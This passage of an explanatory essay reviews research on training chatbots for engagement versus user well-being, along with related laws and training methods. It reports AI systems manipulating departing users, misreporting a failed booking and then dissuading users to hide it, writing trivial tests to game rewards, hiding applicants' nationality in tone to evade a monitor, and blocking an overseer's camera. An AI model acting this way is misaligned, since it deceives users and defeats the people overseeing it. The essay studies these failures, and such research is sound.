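| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the largest increase would raise the share to 13%.

Irvine and colleagues found that choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. This gives the companies' argument some support, since users may have come back because fewer replies had annoyed them. The results also show that conversation length is a poor guide to whether someone will return. The researchers did not measure whether users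 were better off, and they assumed that a chatbot for casual conversation should be as engaging as possible.

### When people use more than they want

A well-meaning online platform can harm its users by giving them more of whatever they consume. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

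In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to visit the platform. The user then consumes one item after another, such as posts or videos, though they could equally be a chatbot's messages. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective side and takes time the user could have spent on something else worth $W$. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, it wants to leave, but after each item the impulsive side carries on anyway with probability $p$. The researchers call $p$ the content's "moreishness".

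The user therefore spends an average of $1/(1-q)$ items enjoying the visit and another $p/(1-p)$ items unable to stop. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$.

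| Interest lasts ($q$) | Moreishness ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As the content becomes more moreish, usage doubles while the benefit to the user shrinks to nothing. A slight further increase makes the user quit, even though every earlier change had looked like an improvement. In the last row, the platform has made its content interesting for longer rather than harder to leave. Visits again average ten items, but the user gains more than in any other row. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish this case from the one where visits are just as long but the user gains nothing.

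Some temptation can be beneficial in this model. If $\bar v$ rises from 2 towards 3 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, so that more tempting content is also better, the net benefit first rises from 5 to about 6.5, at which point visits average 6.2 items. If the platform keeps raising $p$, visits can reach 14.5 items, but by then the benefit has gone.

The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, so the harm comes from its choice of measure, not from greed. A company that earns more when people stay longer has another reason to make the same mistake.

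In the model, retention is better evidence of benefit to the user than time spent. The user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a return shows that the user expects the visit to be worth something. But real users also open apps out of habit, and people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. The flattering GPT-4o candidate that OpenAI tested also did well on daily return.

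Each of the worried user's Sunday visits may be worth the few minutes it takes, but any harm would come in later weeks. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave such effects of past consumption out of their model, though they note that economists include them in models of addictive substances.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot has said she wants to leave, so a reply designed to keep her there works against her stated preference. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps such as Chai's respond when users say goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 11% to 23% contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

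The researchers tested six popular apps. A language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. It did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies to these goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. None of the replies were manipulative at the sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app that made students less lonely in a separate trial.

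The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also claimed to be hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, and pretended to hold the user back physically. De Freitas and colleagues did not establish the source of these tactics, which may have been training, a company's instructions, or the fictional character a chatbot was playing. Chai had published its experiments in training for engagement but had the lowest rate of these tactics among the five, so a company's interest in engagement does not by itself predict how its chatbots will respond to a goodbye.

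To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

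| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
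| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. With the other tactics, anger led people to write more, often to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75%, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user responded politely, as if to avoid giving offence. All of these conversations would count as gains by the usual engagement measures.

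The pleading and the pretended restraint kept people for less than an extra minute and made them much more inclined to abandon the app. A company that looked beyond the next few minutes would have a commercial reason to drop both tactics. The hint was the most effective tactic and did not make people more inclined to abandon the app, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Competition between apps may therefore eliminate the cruder tactics but not the hint.

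The effects were small in absolute terms, at most 82 extra seconds. The participants were paid volunteers who had just met the chatbot, and the researchers measured people's intentions about the app, not whether they left it. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Nobody has tested whether users who have been attached to a companion for months would respond differently, or how hundreds of such replies would affect them.

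Meta's assistant trained on users' heart reactions did the opposite and said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The goodbye that users like best may not be the one that keeps them using the assistant, so how an assistant learns to handle goodbyes depends heavily on whether its developer rewards approval or continued use.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

Companion apps mostly treated all users alike in the farewell tests, but an assistant that learns from feedback could treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

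In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot about something harmful they were tempted to do. Before training, the chatbot gave almost all of them sensible advice. When every user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them.

Since most real users would not reward such replies, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what the conversation revealed about their character, and it encouraged them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of susceptible users initially implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed this cue.

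A model can learn to manipulate even a small minority of users because it can treat different users differently. If it can tell two groups apart, it gets the most reward by giving each group what that group rewards. The same is true of the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, where the best reply to a prompt depends on the scores of replies to that prompt, however rare the prompt is. But rare manipulation is harder to notice. If 2% of conversations are manipulative, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them.

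Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse after training than before. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the test scores.

The researchers also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks but had a side effect in one where the assistant had to book travel with a tool that failed. Without the filter, the assistant learned to tell users it had made the booking. Filtering stopped the lying, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of the trip so that it never had to admit the failure.

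The therapy conversations consisted of a single reply and a rating, so rewarding only the immediate reply was enough to produce manipulation. Williams and colleagues also tried rewards covering up to ten steps. Training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, but they expect better methods to make manipulation over longer periods more effective. An assistant rewarded for a user's return next month could learn to exploit whatever makes that particular user come back.

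The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The models had at most 27 billion parameters and date from 2024. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. When the researchers had the trained chatbot reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, which is a reason not to accept an assistant's own account of its motives.

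### Telling follow-up from manipulation

The timing and friendliness of an assistant's message to a user are not enough to tell whether it is helping him or manipulating him into coming back. It can help to ask whether he agreed to be contacted, whether the messages work without guilt or concealment, whether they would stop once he reached his goal, and whether he would endorse them on reflection.

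The user's agreement is the easiest condition to check. The man with the drinking plan said yes to his weekly message. The participants who told a companion they were leaving wanted to end the conversation, and the companion tried to keep them in it. But agreement is not enough, because someone who cannot stop talking to a companion may eagerly accept daily messages.

The farewell tactics worked through guilt and concealment. A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say works only while the chatbot withholds it. A reminder such as "You asked me to check how many drinks you had this week" is just as effective when the user knows why the assistant sent it. A developer can test whether a message relies on manipulation by randomly assigning users to receive either the original or a plain version that states its purpose and is easy to decline. If the plain version brings back far fewer people,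 the difference came from pressure or curiosity rather than from what the assistant had to offer.

The drinking plan would end if it succeeded, but a companion app designed to bring users back every evening has no result after which it would stop. The lack of an endpoint is not always a bad sign, because some help, such as buprenorphine, works only while it continues, and someone learning Spanish for pleasure may never want to finish. In these cases it is more useful to ask how the company would record a user who got what she wanted and left. If the company judges its product team by a metric that counts her departure as a failure, the team has a reason to prevent it.

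A developer could ask people how much they would like to use an assistant, then compare their answers with how much they actually use it. This would take account of users' reflective preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues' platform could not observe. The developer should ask some time after a conversation and outside the app. People who read the hint were no more inclined to leave than those who read a neutral farewell, so a survey at that moment would have missed the problem. The assistant in Williams and colleagues' study would have passed any test based on immediate approval, because susceptible users liked its bad advice.

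Users also need to know enough to judge whether their visits are good for them. The worried user might sincerely endorse her Sunday visits if nobody had told her that repeated reassurance can prolong a worry. The assistant is not manipulating her, because she chose to come and it told her the truth and did not try to keep her, but it may still be failing her.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have focused on companion chatbots, especially on protecting children and people at risk of suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes like customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant that remembers its users and talks to them about their problems could therefore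 fall within the definition.

Under SB 243, operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

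New York has similar rules. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours during a long one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

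These rules do not restrict the training objective, so a company could train a companion to maximise 30-day retention and still meet every requirement described above. The three-hour reminders would also miss most of the behaviour at issue. De Freitas and colleagues' participants had been chatting for no more than 15 minutes when they received the manipulative replies, and the worried user leaves after five. From July 2027, operators in California must report their crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state each year, but not what they reward in training.

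According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The enacted law contains neither restriction. Read literally, the second restriction might also have covered check-ins the user had agreed to, because their purpose is to get a response.

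Washington and Oregon restrict manipulative engagement techniques in companion chatbots, which California's SB 243 does not, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) states that both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against techniques that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) lists excessive praise, imitating a romantic partnership and prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship among the prohibited techniques.

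This rule addresses re-engagement directly, but it protects only minors and applies to what the chatbot does, not to what its developer rewards. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, when the filter blocked one tactic and the reward stayed the same, the assistant switched to another. A developer that screens out the listed techniques but keeps rewarding return visits may therefore get the same result. The rule could also discourage some useful follow-up, such as a weekly message that a lonely 16-year-old had asked for and might benefit from.

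More rules for children are coming. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's governor signed more bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a bill in June to ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The effect of such laws will depend largely on which products they cover. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

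Several bills were still moving through Congress in the summer of 2026. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved its own children's online safety package in June. A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes several senators calling the House package "toothless".

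The European Union's AI Act covers manipulative techniques that override people's choice or awareness, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics fit that description. But the Act generally imposes few requirements on ordinary chatbots, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page lists addictive interface design and personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities among the problems that prompted the plan. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do something similar to the second. Goodwin did not expect the new law to enter into force before late 2027.

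China's binding measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, place duties on providers concerning emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Dependency builds up over weeks, so a provider may have to look at what happens to its users across many conversations to know whether it is complying.

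## Can assistants be trained on what happens later?

A company that tracks users across many conversations to check for dependency could also train its assistant on the findings. Some training methods use only outcomes up to the end of the conversation, while others use outcomes weeks or months later.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer can estimate how a reply will affect the next few messages without waiting for a real user. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by having a second language model play the user. The assistant writes a candidate reply, and the two models continue the conversation for a few turns. A program then scores the whole conversation, and the average score over several possible continuations becomes the reward for the reply:

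$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including it, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R^*$ is task success plus a language-model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies a program, but assumes that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. Another asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the finished program. The question rated much higher when the evaluation included the next two or three turns, because the user's answer led to a program that worked.

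Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, in this way and tested it with simulated users.

| | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the target text (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Average pass rate of programs | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
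| Interactivity when writing documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The large rise in interactivity is weaker evidence than the other results because the training rewarded a similar rating. But CollabLLM also did better in a study with real users, in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time on the task.

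The training also made the model ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some people in the user study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

CollabLLM could help an assistant find out what the worried user needs, but its reward still covers only what happens during the conversation. It also requires a known measure of success, such as a correct solution or a target document. There is no reference answer for a recurring fear, and a simulated user would have to predict what the real user will do next Sunday.

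### Asking again after the user has acted

Real users can say how advice turned out if someone asks them at the right time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes BITE, a browser extension that tries to do this. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel or job applications, BITE asks them to rate the reply. It then checks the emails they open in Gmail for signs of a related event, such as a hotel confirmation after a conversation about a holiday.

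BITE treats an email as related if it is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two texts, their similarity must exceed one half:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}>0.5$$

The extension then shows the user the original conversation and asks for new ratings.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed on a five-point scale.

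| Rating | Times raised | Times lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Most revisions were unfavourable, but only the change in trust was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.045). Even that result is fragile, because five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time if nothing had really changed. All the ratings also came from the same eight people.

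Some participants had good reasons to change their minds. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. But people may also judge advice more harshly once they know the outcome, even if the advice was reasonable at the time. The survey questions may also have made participants more critical. One said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of the assistant's tendency to affirm her.

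BITE collects ratings but does not train a model on them. Its trigger is also less suited to goals like drinking less, which don't produce a confirmation email the way a hotel booking does. And 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, so the study provides little evidence about personal problems.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index to estimate long-term outcomes before they occur. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes the method.

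The developer starts with records of past users for whom it knows the late outcome $Y$, such as whether a worry had gone after three months. The records also contain early signs $S$, such as how calm the user felt the next day, and background characteristics $X$. From these records the developer estimates the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given early signs and characteristics:

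$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

It then randomly assigns new users to the old assistant ($A=0$) or a new one ($A=1$) and collects only their early signs. The difference in the average index estimates the effect on the late outcome:

$$\hat\tau=\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid A=0]$$

The key assumption, known as surrogacy, is that the early signs capture everything about the choice of assistant that matters for the late outcome:

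$$Y\perp A\mid S,X$$

Surrogacy means that if two similar people show the same early signs, knowing which assistant each used would not help predict who will be better off later. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the method to price discounts, where surrogacy means that a discount affects whether customers stay only through things the company can observe early, such as what they read or watch and how much they spend. The method also assumes comparability, meaning that early signs predict the late outcome as well in the new experiment as in the old records.

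An invented example shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose that among past users with a recurring worry, 60% of those who felt calm the day after a conversation were free of the worry three months later, compared with 30% of the others. With the old assistant, half of users feel calm the next day, so the index predicts that 45% will recover. A new, more soothing assistant raises the share who feel calm to 80% and the predicted recovery rate to 54%.

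But the past users may have felt calm because they had learned to let the worry pass. If the new assistant instead calms users by answering the question for them, calm may not predict recovery as it did before, and perhaps only 35% of the calm users will recover. The true recovery rate would then be 34%, a fall of 11 percentage points, whereas the index predicted a rise of 9.

Training an assistant to maximise the index would make this kind of failure more likely, because it would reward any reply that produces the early signs. The index may therefore be reasonable for comparing a few assistants but dangerous to use as a training reward.

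The index can fail even when the early signs carry the whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something missing from the records may affect both the early signs and the late outcome. A supportive partner, for instance, might make someone calmer the next day and also help them recover. The records would then make the calm seem more helpful than it was. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome, for example by increasing short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention.

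*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) relaxes both assumptions by using the average results of many past experiments instead of individual users' records. Its method compares changes in early results with changes in late ones across those experiments. This requires at least as many experiments as there are early measurements, and usually far more. A developer that measures users weekly for eight weeks would first need at least eight completed experiments with known late outcomes.

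### Learning at two speeds

Late outcomes are too scarce to teach a model how to write, but they may be enough to choose between a few ways of writing. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) use plentiful quick feedback to train a family of policies, or rules for choosing replies or recommendations. They then use slow feedback to learn which policy suits which user. In a simple case, one policy might give a weight of 0.8 to clicks and 0.2 to likes, while another uses 0.4 and 0.6. The system learns from users' later behaviour which weights to use for similar people.

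Suppose training has to set 50 adjustable numbers. If quick feedback can set 49 of them well, slow feedback is needed for only one, which cuts the amount of slow data needed by about 98%. Rastogi and colleagues note that collecting the data might then take weeks instead of years. A reduction this large depends on the quick feedback being right about almost everything.

To learn from past data, the system estimates how well a rule for choosing policies would have done:

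$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

Here $x_i$ describes user $i$, $a_i$ is the policy she received, $p_i$ is the probability with which the system chose it, and $r_i$ is her late outcome. Suppose a developer gave people with recurring worries either the soothing or the probing assistant with equal probability. To estimate what would happen if all of them got the probing one, the developer would count twice the outcome of each person who did get it and ignore the rest.

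Rastogi and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In one, a language model played users such as a child or an expert, and the system learned how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness for each. In the other two, the system recommended types of food or videos. The method achieved better long-term results than optimising the quick feedback alone, usually with little loss in the short term.

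These results are encouraging about the method but provide little evidence about durable benefit. In the conversation experiment, "long-term" meant satisfaction after five turns. In the video experiment, it meant how often simulated users returned, which would favour the soothing assistant. The slow feedback can also be used only to choose among the policies that the quick feedback produced. If none of those policies asks probing questions, the system will not ask any, even with perfect information about users' lives.

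The method is also limited for problems that develop over time, because it treats each user as a new case and does not model how this month's conversations change the person who returns next month. Rastogi and colleagues leave modeling these changes to future work.

### Markers, predictions and whole histories

Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of training signal for well-being, which require very different amounts of resources. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest assessment of the relationship.

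The easiest signal to collect is a set of markers that a judge can look for in a single reply, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider another person's perspective, and offers emotional support without endorsing her interpretation. Psychological research links such features to well-being, but someone still has to check that replies with them lead to better outcomes for users of an assistant. Otherwise the markers are just another proxy, and a model could learn to add a sentence about the other person's perspective to every reply.

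A more expensive option is to train a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Each reply then earns credit according to how much it changes the prediction. Anderson and colleagues suggest a technique from reinforcement learning known as potential-based shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward at each step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

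$\Phi(s)$ is the prediction before the reply and $\Phi(s')$ the prediction after it. With $\gamma=1$, a reply that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 30% to 40% receives a bonus of 0.10, and a later reply that lowers it to 35% receives −0.05. The intermediate predictions cancel in the total, so under standard conditions the bonus helps training find good behaviour sooner without changing which behaviour is best.

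That guarantee holds only if the developer also rewards the real outcome when it arrives. If the predictions are the only reward, the model can exploit any error in them. Anderson and colleagues also stress that the technique does not determine which outcome the developer should aim for.

The hardest signal to collect is a comparison of whole trajectories, which include everything that happened from the first conversation to the eventual outcome. The developer might prefer a trajectory that ended in clarity to one that ended in the user wishing she had seen the problem sooner. The developer can fit scores to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, as with pairs of replies. This removes the need to decide which message led to the outcome, but the developer has to wait for every outcome, and each long trajectory provides very little information about any one reply.

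### How many people a comparison needs

Whichever signal a developer uses, it eventually has to check the signal against how people are doing. Suppose it wants to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two assistants, about the size of the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people in each group is

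$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{d^2}=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution, and $d$ is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. If 30% of people answer the follow-up, the developer has to enrol about 5,230 people in each group, or 10,460 in total.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find that many. But after months of waiting, it would know only which of two versions was better on average, not which replies made it better.

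The calculation also assumes that the people who answer the survey are typical of those who don't. Suppose a soothing assistant helps 400 of 1,000 users recover and a probing one helps 450. Users of the soothing assistant who are still struggling often ignore the survey because they feel embarrassed, while the probing assistant has told its users that setbacks are worth reporting.

| | Soothing assistant | Probing assistant |
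|---|---|---|
| Users who recovered | 400 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Recovered users who answered | 160 (40%) | 180 (40%) |
| Other users who answered | 120 (20%) | 220 (40%) |
| Recovery rate among those who answered | 57% | 45% |

The worse assistant appears better by 12 percentage points, and surveying a million people would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Training on these surveys would also reward an assistant for discouraging answers from people who are doing badly, much as paying a clinic by results rewards it for avoiding severe cases. To estimate the bias, the developer could try much harder to reach a small random sample of the people who did not answer.

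Follow-up also creates sensitive records, because the developer has to link, for example, a conversation about drinking to how much the person drank months later. Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring outcomes can encourage surveillance, and call for measurement to be optional, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have shown that the measures are valid.

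BITE is one example of how to get users' consent. It keeps their browsing history on their own computers and requests only the part from between a conversation and the related event. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web pages. To compare two assistants, developers need to know only which one each person used and how that person fared, but to reward particular replies, they also need the conversations.

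### When the assistant can change what the user wants

Even complete and honest answers would leave a more basic problem. Over several months, an assistant can influence what a user wants. If training rewards her later satisfaction, the assistant can earn that reward by changing what she wants as well as by helping her get it.

Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and become a translator, and the developer rewards the assistant according to how satisfied she is with her working life a year later. If the assistant helps her retrain, she has a 40% chance of succeeding. She will rate her satisfaction 9 out of 10 if she succeeds and 4 if she doesn't, an average of 6. If the assistant instead spends the year persuading her that the ambition was unrealistic, she stays in the job and comes to rate it 7. Persuading her therefore earns the higher reward, although she would have rated staying in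 the job only 4 by her original standards.

Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If the assistant changes those preferences, these methods can reward it for influencing people in ways they would not want. In 2024 work on influenceable rewards, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the assistant's objective when preferences can change. All of them either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

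A longer horizon makes the problem worse because influence has more time to take effect. An assistant will rarely talk someone out of an ambition in one conversation, but it might over fifty. Ruling out all influence is also hard, since people often go to a teacher or a therapist partly to change what they want. If the ambition was unrealistic, a good adviser might have said so too.

### Short steps and a far-sighted judge

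One response is to keep the horizon of training short and leave the thinking about the future to someone else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of its long-run merit:

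$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\;\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which the overseer has to give without seeing what the action led to. For the woman who wants to be a translator, a careers adviser might score each reply by how much it is likely to help her. Her satisfaction a year later would not affect the assistant's reward, so training would not reinforce a gradual attempt to change her mind unless the adviser approved of the individual steps.

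Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where a model could cheat over several steps. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

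In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to approve or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then based its decision on the tone. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

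The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block its view with the other box and then push in both. Agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to learn this trick, and a fully short-sighted agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still did well without cheating.

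Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the model's incentive to control later situations and rewards, but the model can still gain by misleading the overseer into thinking well of its current action. They say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, which can occur within a single reply. Hindsight simulation, which shows people a simulated result of the advice before they rate it, addresses that kind of failure more directly.

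The method also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Expert players at first thought the move was a mistake. The researchers present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for current ones, because developers can usually detect and correct cheating in those.

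### Does a short horizon help if the judge looks ahead?

Before MONA, two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, had debated whether the benefits of this kind of training outweighed its drawbacks. Ngo argued in 2020 that it makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. For example, a supervisor judging a speech would have to predict the audience's reaction instead of waiting to see it. To train a highly capable system this way, the supervisor would have to understand in advance why each good action was good.

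Ngo also pointed out that a model rewarded only for its immediate reply can still act for the long term if whoever scores the reply considers its later effects. In the earlier example, the worried user had more worry-free weeks over a year after the probing reply than after the soothing one. If an overseer scores each reply by how many such weeks they expect to follow, a model that maximises only its immediate score will choose the probing reply, as will a model trained to maximise her worry-free weeks over the whole year. Scoring replies by expected return visits would be just as far-sighted, but harmful, because it would favour the soothing reply.

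This holds generally. For any approval score $M(s,a)$, there is a reward that leads to the same best behaviour under long-horizon training:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

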